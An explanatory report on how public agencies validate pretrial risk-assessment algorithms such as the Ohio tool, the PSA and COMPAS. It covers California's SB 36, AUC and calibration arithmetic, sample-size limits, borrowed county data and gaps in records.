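# Agencies required to evaluate algorithms they lack the capacity to assess

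## What it means to validate a risk tool

Public agencies use algorithms to help decide whom to release from jail, how closely to supervise people on probation and which reports of child neglect to investigate. Some laws now require agencies that use or regulate such algorithms to show that the algorithms are accurate and fair. An agency often gets its algorithm from someone else and may employ nobody who has ever tested one.

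County pretrial offices advise judges on whether an arrested person can go home until trial, and many first score the person with a formula. Multnomah County, Oregon, noted in January 2026, when it published its own check, that such formulas have become widespread in American courts. California put its pretrial offices in this position with *SB 36* (2019), which requires every office that uses a formula to "validate" it at least once every three years, on the latest data from its own jurisdiction or, failing that, from a similar one in the state. In Yolo County, nine officers do the scoring with a formula that University of Cincinnati researchers built for Ohio, and the county has to find out whether it also works in Yolo.

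### The formula

A risk tool is a scoring formula that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or commit a new offense. Yolo's tool, the Pretrial Assessment Tool of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, has seven items: age at first arrest, recent warrants for missing court, previous jail stays, employment, housing stability, recent illegal drug use, and the severity of any drug problem. An officer interviews the person, checks the answers against records, and adds up the points. A total of 0 to 2 means low risk, 3 to 5 means moderate risk, and 6 to 9 means high risk. The judge receives the score along with other information and makes the decision.

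Developers derive the points from past cases. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. The PSA's developers tested hundreds of factors and kept nine, which cover age, the current charge and the person's record. The tool produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

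That procedure doesn't guarantee that the points suit a county outside the sample. RDA Consulting's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study* (2024), which Yolo County commissioned, explains that a tool tends to lose accuracy when it moves to a new place because the people, laws, agency policies and local style of supervision all differ. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?*, a guide from the US Justice Department, warns that an agency risks misusing a tool developed on a significantly different group of people. This is why there is demand for local validation, which means validating a tool on people from the place where it is used.

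### From scores to outcomes

A validation compares a tool's predictions with what later happened to the people it scored. SB 36 defines validation as using "scientifically accepted methods to measure" how accurately and reliably the tool assesses the risk of missed court dates and new crimes, along with any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. The definition sets no minimum result for the tool, so an agency could meet it by publishing a bad one.

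Validation begins with linking each score to an outcome, which is hard because different offices hold the scores and the outcomes. For its *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021), the Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, collected jail bookings from sheriffs, scores from probation departments, warrants from the courts and arrests from the state's justice department. Most counties kept these in separate systems, and some records never matched. The linking was easier in Yolo County, where the probation department gave RDA three files with the names removed and RDA joined them by an identification number.

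RDA started with 1,863 people whom officers had scored between 2020 and 2023, but its final sample included only 729 of them, or 39 percent. For 103 people, it found no release decision close enough in time to the score. Another 138 had not yet had the three months of follow-up that the study required, and 893 were never released before trial.

Of those 729, 229 "failed" within three months: 73 missed court, 40 had a new offense, and 116 lost their release for breaking its conditions. The failure rate was 9 percent in the low-risk band, 23 percent in the moderate band and 48 percent in the high-risk band. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's minimal test of validity is that people rated high-risk should reoffend at a higher rate than people rated low-risk. Yolo's tool easily passes the equivalent test for failures of all kinds.

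### AUC and calibration

The first is the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Suppose five people are released before trial. Two miss court, with scores of 5 and 3, and three appear, with scores of 4, 3 and 1. Pairing each person who missed court with each person who appeared gives six pairs. A pair counts for one point if the person who missed court had the higher score, and half a point if the scores tie. The pairs involving the person who scored 5 add up to three points, and those involving the person who missed court with a 3 add up to one and a half. The total is 4.5 points out of 6, an AUC of 0.75.

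The same count can be done with Yolo's published table, which gives 229 × 500 = 114,500 pairs. The person who failed was in the higher risk band in 58,885 of them and in the same band in 40,415, which gives an AUC of 0.69. RDA used the full 0-to-9 score and got 0.72. The AUC is lower with bands because an officer who reports "moderate" instead of "4" discards information.

*Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.66 for new violent arrests using the PSA's underlying scale. Judges in San Francisco see only the yes-or-no flag, which had an AUC of 0.57, a figure the paper gives in its footnotes.

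An AUC of 0.65 means that the tool puts about a third of pairs in the wrong order. People often misread the AUC as a share of correct predictions. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a website critical of these tools, takes a value of 0.65 to mean that over a third of the people scored are mislabeled. The number of people mislabeled depends on where the agency draws the line between low and high risk, which does not affect the AUC.

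AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the predicted rates match the actual ones. If a tool gives each of 100 people a 20 percent risk, about 20 of them should have the outcome. If only 10 do, the tool has predicted twice the actual risk. Its AUC could still be excellent, because doubling everyone's predicted risk doesn't change how the tool ranks them.

San Francisco had roughly the opposite problem. In the national sample that Skog and Lacoe used for comparison, police rearrested 10 percent of people with the lowest PSA score for new arrests and 55 percent of those with the highest. In San Francisco, the rates were 33 and 74 percent. Rearrest rates there still rose with each step of the scale, but they were much higher than in the national sample. Some of the gap may come from record-keeping, because the San Francisco study counted arrests anywhere in California, while studies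 confined to local records miss some. Even so, a San Francisco judge who took the lowest score to mean a 10 percent chance of rearrest would have greatly underestimated the risk.

The evaluator then repeats both measures for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Skog and Lacoe found no significant difference in how well the missed-court scale ranked Black and white defendants. Yet among people with a score of 4, 49 percent of Black defendants came to every hearing, compared with 32 percent of white defendants. The same score overstated the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants, and comparing AUCs alone would not have shown this.

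The last step is publication, which SB 36 also requires. Published tables let a stranger redo the arithmetic, as with Yolo's 114,500 pairs.

### How many people it takes

An AUC from a small sample may be far from the true one. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave the standard way to work out how far. Write A for the AUC, n₁ for the number of people with the outcome and n₀ for the number without. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would bounce around from sample to sample, is

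SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁ × n₀) )

Q₁ is the chance that two random people with the outcome both outscore one without it. Q₂ is the chance that one person with the outcome outscores two without it. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the exact shape of the distribution makes little difference and that Q₁ can be approximated well enough by A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ by 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

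For a tool with an AUC of 0.68, tested on 200 people of whom 60 (30 percent) have the outcome, Q₁ is 0.515, Q₂ is 0.550 and A² is 0.462. The sum in the square brackets is 15.57. Dividing it by 60 × 140 = 8,400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.043. The 95% interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.68.

| People in the study | With the outcome | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.68 |
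|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 14 | 0.090 | 0.50 to 0.86 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.043 | 0.60 to 0.76 |
| 800 | 240 | 0.021 | 0.64 to 0.72 |

Napa County's 588 assessments yielded only 45 usable cases in the Judicial Council's study. With 45 people, an agency cannot distinguish a tool that does no better than chance from a very good one. The Judicial Council sensibly declined to report results for samples of 200 or fewer, though the confidence interval is still wide at 200. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many people.

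Rare outcomes reduce precision further, because precision depends more on how many people had the outcome than on how many were studied. Only 40 of the 729 people in Yolo's study had a new offense. RDA's AUC for new offenses was 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.66, which includes the 0.5 expected from chance. RDA rated this result "fair" and did not change its overall verdict. It had some justification, since the developers designed the tool to predict failure of any kind, and the interval for that outcome, 0.68 to 0.75, is well above chance. But SB 36 names the risk of new crime separately, and Yolo's study did not establish whether the tool predicts it.

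Comparing groups requires an even larger sample. According to Hanley and McNeil's table, a study needs 652 people with the outcome and 652 without it in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a tool's AUC is 0.70 for one group and 0.75 for another. If three in ten people have the outcome, the same method requires about 1,700 people per group. Yolo had 301 white defendants, 251 Hispanic, 120 Black and 57 of other races.

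RDA found an AUC of 0.79 for Black defendants and 0.67 for white ones, and judged that the gap might be chance because the two 95% intervals overlap. That test is too lenient, because intervals can overlap even when the difference between groups is significant. The gap is about 2.1 times its standard error, slightly above the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. But four groups make six pairs to compare, so one borderline result is weak evidence that the tool ranks Black defendants more accurately. RDA's conclusion that there were "no detectable biases" has better support from a second check, which found no significant racial difference in failure rates among people with the same score. Still, that conclusion partly reflects the limited power of a sample this size to detect bias.

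### Good, or limited?

Once the agency has a number, it has to decide whether that number is good enough, and the answer depends on whose rating scale it borrows. The Judicial Council and RDA both used a scale from a 2013 review of risk tools in American corrections. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the probation service's algorithms in 2025 for *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") and took its scale from a guide to diagnostic tests in emergency medicine.

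| AUC | California's reports | Dutch inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | poor | not predictive |
| 0.55 to 0.59 | fair | not predictive |
| 0.60 to 0.63 | fair | limited |
| 0.64 to 0.70 | good | limited |
| 0.71 to 0.79 | excellent | reasonable |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | excellent | good or very good |
| 0.90 and above | excellent | perfect |

An AUC of 0.68 is "good" on the Californian scale but "limited" on the Dutch one. Yolo's 0.72 drops from "excellent" on the Californian scale to "reasonable" on the Dutch scale, and its 0.58 for new offenses drops from "fair" to "not predictive". The interval for 200 people in the earlier example runs from "fair" to "excellent" on the Californian scale.

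Predicting what people will do is harder than reading a scan, so there is a case for a more lenient scale in criminal justice. But if everything from 0.71 to 1.00 counts as excellent, developers have little reason to improve a tool that already scores 0.71. A judge would want to know how often people with a given score fail and how certain that estimate is. The failure rate at each score, printed with its interval, would be more useful to a judge than the labels on either scale.

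### The people who stayed in jail

All these numbers describe people who were released before trial. Someone held in jail until trial cannot miss court or commit a new crime in the community, so there is no outcome to compare with the score. The people left out also differ from those released. In San Francisco, 3,530 of the 13,411 people in Skog and Lacoe's data stayed in jail for the whole pretrial period. The PSA had flagged 31 percent of them for violence, compared with 12 percent of those released. Skog and Lacoe acknowledge that this leaves a biased sample, and say they followed earlier validations and the law so that places could be compared.

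It is hard to know which way the bias runs. A judge who releases a high-scoring person may have good reasons that the score leaves out, such as a steady family. If so, the high scorers who are released do better than those in jail would have, and the study makes the tool look less predictive than it is. Close supervision of high scorers would have the same effect. The Judicial Council wanted to examine supervision but gave up because the counties' data were too poor.

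Strict release conditions can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. About half of Yolo's failures were revocations, for breaches such as ignoring the rules of GPS monitoring. People released on their own recognizance typically have no such conditions to break. If a high score makes strict conditions more likely, the score itself raises the chance of the failure it predicts.

### Why it has to be done again

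Even a sound validation becomes outdated as populations, laws and records change. *PSA Requirements* (2022), Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's guidance for places that use the PSA, recommends validating the tool before first use, or after one year if that is impossible, and revalidating it every few years by repeating the study on newer data.

The mix of people a tool scores can change very fast. In the pandemic, California's emergency rules sent many people home with a citation or on zero bail before anybody scored them. The Sacramento County Probation Department's *Sacramento PSA Validation* (2022) concluded that the people it did assess were very likely different, in number and in kind, from those it would otherwise have assessed. A study of that period may therefore be a poor guide to the years after it. Differences in time and place can also add up. OxRec, the tool that Dutch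 probation officers use for most cases, was built from data on Swedish prisoners, and by 2025 that data was 16 to 24 years old. Its AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 when its developer tried it on Dutch cases.

### Checking the software

Validating a formula also doesn't show that the software officers use computes it correctly. That requires a separate implementation check. The Dutch probation service had a validation of OxRec but no implementation check, and from 2018 its software ran with two of the formulas swapped.

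Validation can miss a fault like this in two ways. Researchers may recompute scores from old records using the published formula, which doesn't test the software at all. If they use the scores on file instead, the fault will show up as a lower AUC or poor calibration, but a change in the population would look the same, so they have no reason to suspect a programming error.

Reconstructed scores can differ widely from real ones even when the software works, as they did in San Francisco. For a study in 2016, before the county adopted the PSA, a researcher rebuilt scores from local records, and 76 percent of cases got one of the two lowest scores for risk of missing court. Skog and Lacoe found that only 50 percent of cases were scored that low when staff used statewide records. They attribute most of the difference to missed court dates in other counties, which the local records left out.

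In an implementation check, someone enters made-up cases into the tool and compares its results with answers worked out by hand. This requires no outcome data and hardly any statistics, and for a seven-item tool it might take an afternoon.

### What an agency needs

An agency can do all this only if it has data, staff, money, access to the tool and the authority to stop using it.

Data is the hardest resource for a small county to get, because spending more money won't produce more arrests to study. The Public Policy Institute of California's *Reforming Pretrial Justice in California* (2020) estimated that, under a bail reform then awaiting a referendum, fewer than 110 people a year would go through risk assessment in Mono County. If Mono kept the same share of cases as Yolo did, it would gain about 43 usable cases a year and need more than four years to reach 200, but the law allows only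 three. SB 36 lets a county use a similar county's data, which solves the sample-size problem but means the validation is no longer local.

Staff and money can partly substitute for each other. Yolo's nine officers know how to score people, but estimating an AUC is a different skill, so the county hired RDA. The MacArthur Foundation paid for Pennington County, South Dakota, to have outside help with 4,570 cases, according to Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025). Riverside County, California, proposed adding validation to its contract with Northpointe, which licenses the tool to the county.

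An agency can easily access a tool's scoring rules when the developer publishes the items and points, as with the PSA and the Ohio tool. If the formula is secret, the agency can still compute an AUC from the scores on file, but it cannot check whether the software applies the formula correctly.

Acting on the results of a validation takes authority. The Dutch inspectorate thought it logical for the probation service to repair OxRec as quickly as possible, or to suspend it if a quick repair was impossible. It added that it had not studied the effects of a suspension, and that the service said the operational effects would be very harmful. Dutch probation officers have to use a risk tool when they advise the courts, so suspending OxRec would have changed how the service does its main job.

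## California counties and the pretrial validation law

SB 36 requires counties with very unequal means to validate their pretrial risk assessment tools. By the end of 2020, Los Angeles County had carried out 73,437 risk assessments under a state pilot program, and Modoc County had carried out 226. The Judicial Council validated the tools of the biggest pilot counties, Yolo County hired consultants, and at least two small counties cited other counties' data.

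### What the law requires

The bill was originally much stricter. Its March 2019 draft, the California Legislature's *Pretrial release* (2019), counted a tool as "validated" only if scientific research had demonstrated that it was accurate and reliable. The draft also required an evaluation of every item in the formula and of the formula as a whole, and agencies had to repeat the process every six months.

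The law that the California Legislature passed later that year requires agencies only to measure accuracy and bias, every three years. The slower schedule makes sense, since Yolo County would have collected only about 100 usable cases in six months. Dropping the draft's requirement for a good result is harder to defend, because that requirement made it possible for a tool to fail.

An agency that borrows data must take it from "a similar jurisdiction within California", but the law does not define "similar" and sets no minimum number of cases. It also contains no penalty and relies mainly on publicity for enforcement, because the Judicial Council must keep a list of the agencies that have complied.

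The final law is stricter about secrecy than the draft. Agencies must publish each item in the tool, its weight and how officers score it, along with the validation studies. Before choosing a tool, they must "ensure" that they can meet these terms, whereas the draft required them to "consider" whether they could. A county that follows this rule can't adopt a tool whose developer keeps the scoring secret.

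The bill set the first deadline at January 1, 2021, but the date that eventually applied was July 1, 2021. That left most counties little time to gather cases, much of it during the pandemic.

### The first statewide study

The Judicial Council of California published its validation in June 2021, just before the deadline. It covered the pilot program, which had a state budget of $75 million and included 17 of California's 58 trial courts. The Nevada and Sierra courts ran a joint project, so there were 16 projects. The pilot courts used the PSA, the Ohio tool, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), and two variants of the VPRAI, the VPRAI-R and the VPRAI-O.

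The Council began with 134,253 assessments and ended with 23,353 usable cases, or 17 percent. In its text the Council calls the larger number "assessed bookings", but its county table shows that this number counts all assessments, of which 111,913 matched a jail booking. About 58,400 of those bookings were for cases that had finished, and in about 23,400 of these the person had been released before trial.

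The table below gives the figures for nine of the 15 projects that the Council listed. (Tulare County, the sixteenth, is missing from its table.)

| County | Tool | Assessments | Matched to a booking | Case finished | Released, so usable | What the Council could test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | PSA | 73,437 | 72,594 | 29,926 | 13,247 | accuracy and bias |
| San Joaquin | VPRAI | 26,950 | 18,304 | 16,678 | 6,715 | accuracy and bias |
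| Sacramento | PSA | 16,808 | 6,018 | 3,561 | 1,303 | accuracy and bias |
| Ventura | Ohio | 3,747 | 3,081 | 1,624 | 725 | accuracy |
| Sonoma | PSA | 1,902 | 1,465 | 683 | 218 | accuracy |
| Calaveras | PSA | 301 | 232 | 150 | 63 | nothing |
| Tuolumne | PSA | 343 | 491 | 77 | 17 | nothing |
| Kings | VPRAI-O | 691 | 250 | 51 | 13 | nothing |
| Modoc | Ohio | 226 | 173 | 16 | 4 | nothing |

SB 36 requires every agency to test for both accuracy and bias. The Council's minimum was just over 200 cases for reporting accuracy and 1,000 for testing bias, with more than 200 in each group. Eight of the 15 projects were too small for either test, and four were large enough only for accuracy. The state's researchers, who had pilot money and access to four sets of records, could therefore do both tests only in Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Joaquin.

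Sacramento lost almost two thirds of its assessments when matching them to bookings, though some of these may have been repeat assessments for a single booking. Tuolumne matched 343 assessments to 491 bookings, perhaps because one assessment can match several bookings. The largest loss statewide came from unfinished cases, because the Council counted outcomes only once a case had ended and the pandemic had slowed the courts. Later studies could recover many of those cases.

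### How well the tools predicted

The Council pooled data from counties that shared a tool, which gave it enough cases to test four of the five tools. The ratings below use the lenient Californian AUC scale, and the case counts are sums of the county figures.

| Tool | Usable cases | Largest contributor | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 14,848 | Los Angeles, 89% | good | excellent | fair |
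| VPRAI | 6,980 | San Joaquin, 96% | good | good | fair |
| Ohio | 835 | Ventura, 87% | fair | good | fair |
| VPRAI-R | 780 | Alameda, 47% | excellent | excellent | good |

These are respectable results. All four tools did better than chance in California, and no confidence interval fell below "fair". Failure rates generally rose with the score, with small exceptions such as a slight dip in missed court dates at the top of the PSA's scale.

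SB 36 concerns the risk of "a new criminal offense", which no record captures directly, so the measured rate depends on the record used. Depending on the tool, police rearrested 32 to 38 percent of the people in the study, prosecutors filed charges against 12 to 18 percent, and courts convicted 9 to 12 percent. The last two figures are probably too low, because courts don't report everything to the state's justice department. The Council rightly published results for all three measures.

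The developer of the Virginia tools designed them to predict missed court dates, new arrests and breaches of release conditions taken together. The counties' data on breaches were so poor that the Council left breaches out and tested the tools against only the other two outcomes.

### Differences by race and sex

The PSA ranked Hispanic defendants by their risk of new arrest and new conviction more accurately than it ranked white or Black defendants. Among people with the same score, Black defendants were less likely than white defendants to have a new arrest, charge or conviction, so the tool overstated their risk relative to white defendants. However, Black and Hispanic defendants had more new violent arrests than white defendants with the same result, so the tool understated their relative risk of violent arrest.

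The VPRAI was instead less accurate at ranking Black defendants by their risk of missed court dates and new arrests than at ranking white or Hispanic defendants. At low scores, Black defendants failed more often than white defendants with the same score, and at a score of 6 they failed less often. A judge relying on the VPRAI would therefore underestimate the risk of low-scoring Black defendants and overestimate the risk of high-scoring ones, compared with white defendants.

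Both tools also overstated women's risk of a new arrest relative to men's. On the VPRAI, however, women were more likely to miss court than men with the same score.

These findings don't show whether a given county's tool is biased. Among counties using the PSA, only Los Angeles and Sacramento were big enough for the Council to analyze individually. One had a pattern like the pooled one for new arrests and charges, and the other had no detectable racial difference at any score. If two large counties with the same tool can differ like this, a small county can't safely assume that the pooled pattern, good or bad, applies to it.

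The Judicial Council of California responded by calling for research into the causes and into possible changes to the tools' items or weights. SB 36 also required the Council to recommend ways of reducing bias. Its *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) made four general recommendations and left each pilot county to devise its own strategy, based partly on its validation results, but the 2021 study had no local results for eight of the projects.

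Counties don't seem to have kept or dropped tools because of their accuracy. The VPRAI-R had the best ratings of the four tools, though on the smallest sample. Alameda, its largest user in the study, replaced it with the PSA in October 2022. By the time of the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), 37 counties used the PSA or were moving to it. They said they chose it because it needs no interview, relies on data available at booking and reduces staff workload. Those are good reasons for a short-staffed agency, but a validation study doesn't assess them.

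### Borrowed validation

Mono County had too few arrests to validate a tool by itself. Its short web page, *Pretrial Risk Assessment compliance with SB 36 and AB 3364*, names the Ohio tool and links to a Judicial Council document for the validation. The page says "Modoc County's data is used as it is a similar jurisdiction". Sutter County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment compliance with SB 36 & AB 3364* has nearly the same wording and the same link, but names the PSA and cites Calaveras and Tuolumne counties.

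Neither page explains what makes the counties similar or gives the number of cases behind the claim. The Council's June 2021 study had 4 usable cases from Modoc, 63 from Calaveras and 17 from Tuolumne, and the Council had judged all three counties too small to validate their own tools. If one of Modoc's four people failed, an AUC would be based on only three comparisons, between that person and each of the others. Calaveras and Tuolumne, the two counties Sutter relied on, had 80 cases between them, so a measured AUC of 0.68 would be consistent with a true value between about 0.55 and 0.81.

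The references don't lead to a local study either. Calaveras is one of the counties Sutter borrowed from, and its probation department's equivalent page, *SB 36 Pretrial Release*, just directs readers to the Judicial Council's website.

Larger samples may have replaced these. The Council later published separate studies of bigger counties, including Los Angeles in July 2021 and Sonoma in January 2023. Sacramento's second validation, published in 2022, used data up to January 2022. The R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, lists a 2022 validation of the whole pilot program among its sources. The document that Mono and Sutter link to is probably older than that validation, because its file number falls between those of Council papers from November 2020 and September 2021.

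More time could have helped Sutter more than Mono. Calaveras and Tuolumne kept sending records on individual cases, and at their 2020 pace they could have passed a combined 200 usable cases by the end of 2023. Modoc stopped sending them in June 2021. At its earlier pace, it would have had about 270 assessed bookings by then. Even if every case had finished and half of the people had been released before trial, only 135 cases would have been usable.

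Mono's claim may also concern the wrong tool. The county's page names the Ohio tool, but the Judicial Council of California listed Mono as using the PSA in April 2026, so at least one of the two must be out of date. If Mono has switched to the PSA, Modoc's data on the Ohio tool can't validate it, however many cases Modoc has.

Neither county evaded the law, since SB 36 expressly allows counties to borrow data and both disclosed that they had done so. But the law accepts borrowed data in place of local data and does not require the county supplying it to have enough. Small counties tend to resemble other small counties, so the rule directs those with too few cases to others with the same problem.

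### Would pooled results be better?

A small county could reasonably argue that it doesn't need its own study because the pooled results are better evidence about its tool than anything it could produce. This is often true for AUC. A study of 45 local cases has a standard error of about 0.09, so the pooled figure will usually be closer to the truth unless the tool's real AUC in that county differs from the pooled one by about that much or more. Modoc has only four cases, so the pooled figure is clearly the better estimate there.

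The reply is weaker than it looks, though, because the counties contributed very unequal numbers of cases to the pools. Los Angeles supplied 89 percent of the PSA cases, so Sutter would be relying mostly on data from Los Angeles, which is not a similar jurisdiction. Ventura supplied 87 percent of the cases for the Ohio tool.

Pooling also works less well for calibration than for ranking. The share of people who missed court ranged from 9.7 percent to 36.5 percent across groups of counties using different tools, so a judge in a small county who relied on the pooled failure rate could badly misjudge the local one. The county could reduce this risk by publishing its own overall failure rate next to the pooled AUC. Estimating that rate takes far fewer cases than a validation, but SB 36 doesn't require counties to publish it.

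It is also unclear whether a statewide pool dominated by Los Angeles counts as "a similar jurisdiction" under the law. Four cases from Modoc fit a literal reading better than 835 cases from all the pilot counties that used the Ohio tool.

The pools of cases are changing as counties switch tools. San Joaquin and Ventura, which supplied most of the cases for the VPRAI and the Ohio tool, had both moved to the PSA by April 2026. Ten counties still used the Ohio tool, but only three of them (Modoc, Napa and Yuba) had been in the 2021 sample, and together they supplied 98 usable cases. The PSA's pool should become larger and more varied, giving the counties that have moved to it better evidence from other counties to use.

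### Missing records

SB 36 also requires a yearly statewide report on releases, outcomes and possible bias, with figures broken down by race, sex, offense and ZIP code, among other categories. ZIP codes could show whether people from some neighborhoods stay in jail more often than others. But 76 percent of cases in the Judicial Council's July 2023 data report had no ZIP code, as did 66 percent in its December 2024 report. Most of the ZIP codes that did appear in the 2024 report had fewer than 30 people, too few to publish under the Council's privacy rules. Neither report gives any results by ZIP code.

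By then, fewer counties were sending case-level records, which follow one person from booking to the end of the case. Modoc, Sierra, Tulare and Kings had stopped between June 2021 and January 2023 because of limits in their case management systems and data collection. They switched to summary totals, which can't be used for validation because they don't link scores to outcomes. Los Angeles, which had supplied more than half of the bookings in the report's county table, paused in January 2023 while it upgraded its systems.

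Kings County is the extreme case. It was the only county that used the VPRAI-O, and the Council had just 14 usable cases for the tool in 2021 and 17 in the December 2024 report, which covered data through 2023. Kings had switched to the PSA by April 2026, so the Council never had enough cases to test the VPRAI-O.

The records that counties did send could still be misleading. Los Angeles couldn't separate new arrests from other jail bookings, such as those of people starting a sentence. San Joaquin recorded some people as released on their own recognizance when the jail had released them with a citation. During the pandemic, at least one county didn't distinguish people who paid bail from people whose bail was zero. The Council disclosed each of these problems in its notes, but it couldn't supply information that the counties hadn't recorded.

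These reports don't cover the 41 courts outside the pilot. The Council says that only the pilot courts had the infrastructure to meet the reporting rules, and that the rules apply to other counties only where there is enough funding. That reading of the rules is open to question, because the bill attaches the funding condition to "other agencies" and separately covers agencies "otherwise funded by the state to perform risk assessments", with no such condition. The state has funded pretrial programs in every county since 2021. But even if the rules apply without the funding condition, a county that lacks the necessary database couldn't meet them.

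The Judicial Council of California's 2026 report covers that wider program and relies mostly on summary totals. Thirty-three courts had sent all the required data for the year to June 2025, and the rest had sent part of it. Los Angeles was still missing, although its court received the largest share of the program's money that year, $16.5 million. The Council expected Los Angeles to resume case-level reporting within the next year, with new arrests properly marked.

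Council staff noticed that the number of assessed bookings in San Joaquin had not risen as new bookings came in. They found a way to standardize the county's files so that related events matched, which substantially raised the share of assessments linked to a booking. The staff also checked their own past reports and found that one table had counted several years of bookings as a single year's. It showed 1,102,000 bookings of men for 2022–23 instead of 485,000.

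The program's budget fell from $70 million to about $64 million in 2025–26, and the Council expected it to fall to about $49 million the year after. The Council has promised to support counties that send case-level data, but only as far as its resources allow.

Courts can also struggle to check figures from the agencies that serve them. In San Francisco, a nonprofit called SF Pretrial supervises about 1,700 people on an average day. The Superior Court of California (2026) considered a review of eight progress reports on four of these people and was "not confident" that the data represented the people served. SF Pretrial's "safety rate" was 96 percent, compared with 61 to 73 percent in the state's pilot program. The two rates almost certainly measure different things, since Skog and Lacoe found that even among San Francisco's lowest-scoring defendants, police rearrested a third.

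### Who has complied?

A public list was supposed to show which agencies comply with SB 36. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page on the law describes the data reports, the validation studies and the report on bias, but doesn't mention the list. Without it, a resident has to look for each county's web page and judge whether a link to someone else's study is enough to comply.

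The Council's 2026 report states that all 58 courts receive scores from "validated" tools. Under SB 36, a tool can be called validated in both Los Angeles, with 13,247 cases, and Modoc, with four. A judge who sees that label on a county's website learns very little about how well the tool works there.

### Yolo's alternative

Yolo County was outside the pilot, so the Council's 2021 study did not include it, but it already had some experience with validation. Oneto (2021), a manager in the county's probation department, says in the presentation *Validation of Yolo County Probation's Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool (ORAS-PAT)* that a federal grant paid for the county's pretrial unit in 2009. Its first tool, STRONG, was validated in 2012, seven years before SB 36.

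For the Ohio tool, the county hired Bauman Consulting Group (2021), which analyzed the probation department's raw data and planned to check for bias by race, sex, age and type of crime. Bauman warned that the tool can estimate the risk of failure but "is not designed to determine what type of failure is likely". RDA Consulting's 2024 study supports that warning, because it couldn't show that the tool predicts new offenses.

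The second study came within the three-year limit and used Yolo's own cases, and a reader can see its weaknesses. Yolo also collects more outcome data than the state requires, and the Council's 2026 report names only Yolo and Solano as doing this.

Yolo had more state funding and far more cases than Mono. Its court received $770,010 from the state's pretrial program in 2024–25, compared with $200,000 each for Mono, Sutter and Modoc. But other evaluators could copy RDA's three-month follow-up at no extra cost. Because it didn't wait for the case to end, RDA dropped only 7 percent of its starting group for lack of follow-up, while the Council lost nearly half of its matched bookings because the cases were still open. A three-month window misses later failures, but in counties with slow courts and few arrests it would leave many more people to study.

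## COMPAS and validation by the vendor

California counties that follow SB 36 can't adopt a pretrial tool with secret scoring rules, but agencies in many other places have bought one. COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial risk tool whose vendor treats the formula as a trade secret. Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded the vendor, Northpointe, in 1989. They sold it to a Canadian conglomerate in 2011, according to *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. The company is now called Equivant.

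COMPAS uses up to 137 questions, which officers answer from interviews and criminal records. The software turns the answers into separate scores for the risk of a new arrest, a violent offense and a missed court date. Each score runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 meaning low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

A COMPAS score is a rank rather than a probability. Lansing (2012), in *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, explains that New York's scores were set by sorting a reference group by raw score and dividing it into ten roughly equal parts. A score of 10 means that a person resembles the riskiest tenth of that group, so the risk it indicates depends on who was in the group.

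### What a buyer can inspect

A buyer sees the questions, answers and scores, and sometimes a little more. Lansing, a researcher at New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services, could list the inputs to the state's recidivism score: three subscales (criminal involvement, problems with education and work, and substance abuse), age at first arrest, age at assessment, and arrests per year since the first. Her list doesn't give the weights. When ProPublica asked about the formula in 2016, Northpointe shared the basics but withheld the calculations.

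The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA) recommends transparent, not-for-profit tools. Its research review, *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), quotes researchers who complain that the company won't share COMPAS's "factors, weights, scaling, and detailed validations". New York's list shows that this complaint overstates how secret the factors are, at least for one buyer.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the implementation and from explaining a strange score. ProPublica interviewed a Florida shoplifter with a record of aggravated assault, theft and drug trafficking who had scored 3 out of 10. He was surprised the score was so low and guessed that the county hadn't counted his five years in a Massachusetts prison. An officer could look for the reason behind a strange score from the Ohio tool by adding up the points again, but an outsider can't tell whether this COMPAS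 score came from a missing record, faulty software, or the formula working as designed.

### Three buyers

| Buyer | Use began | First local validation | Who ran it | Cases | AUC for new arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broward County, Florida | May 2008 | September 2010 | Florida State University, for the sheriff | 5,575 | not reported; about 0.69 from the published tables |
| New York State, outside New York City | pilot in 2001, full use from December 2007 | September 2012 | the state's own research office | 16,303 | 0.71 |
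| Wisconsin | 2012 | none by July 2016 | – | – | – |

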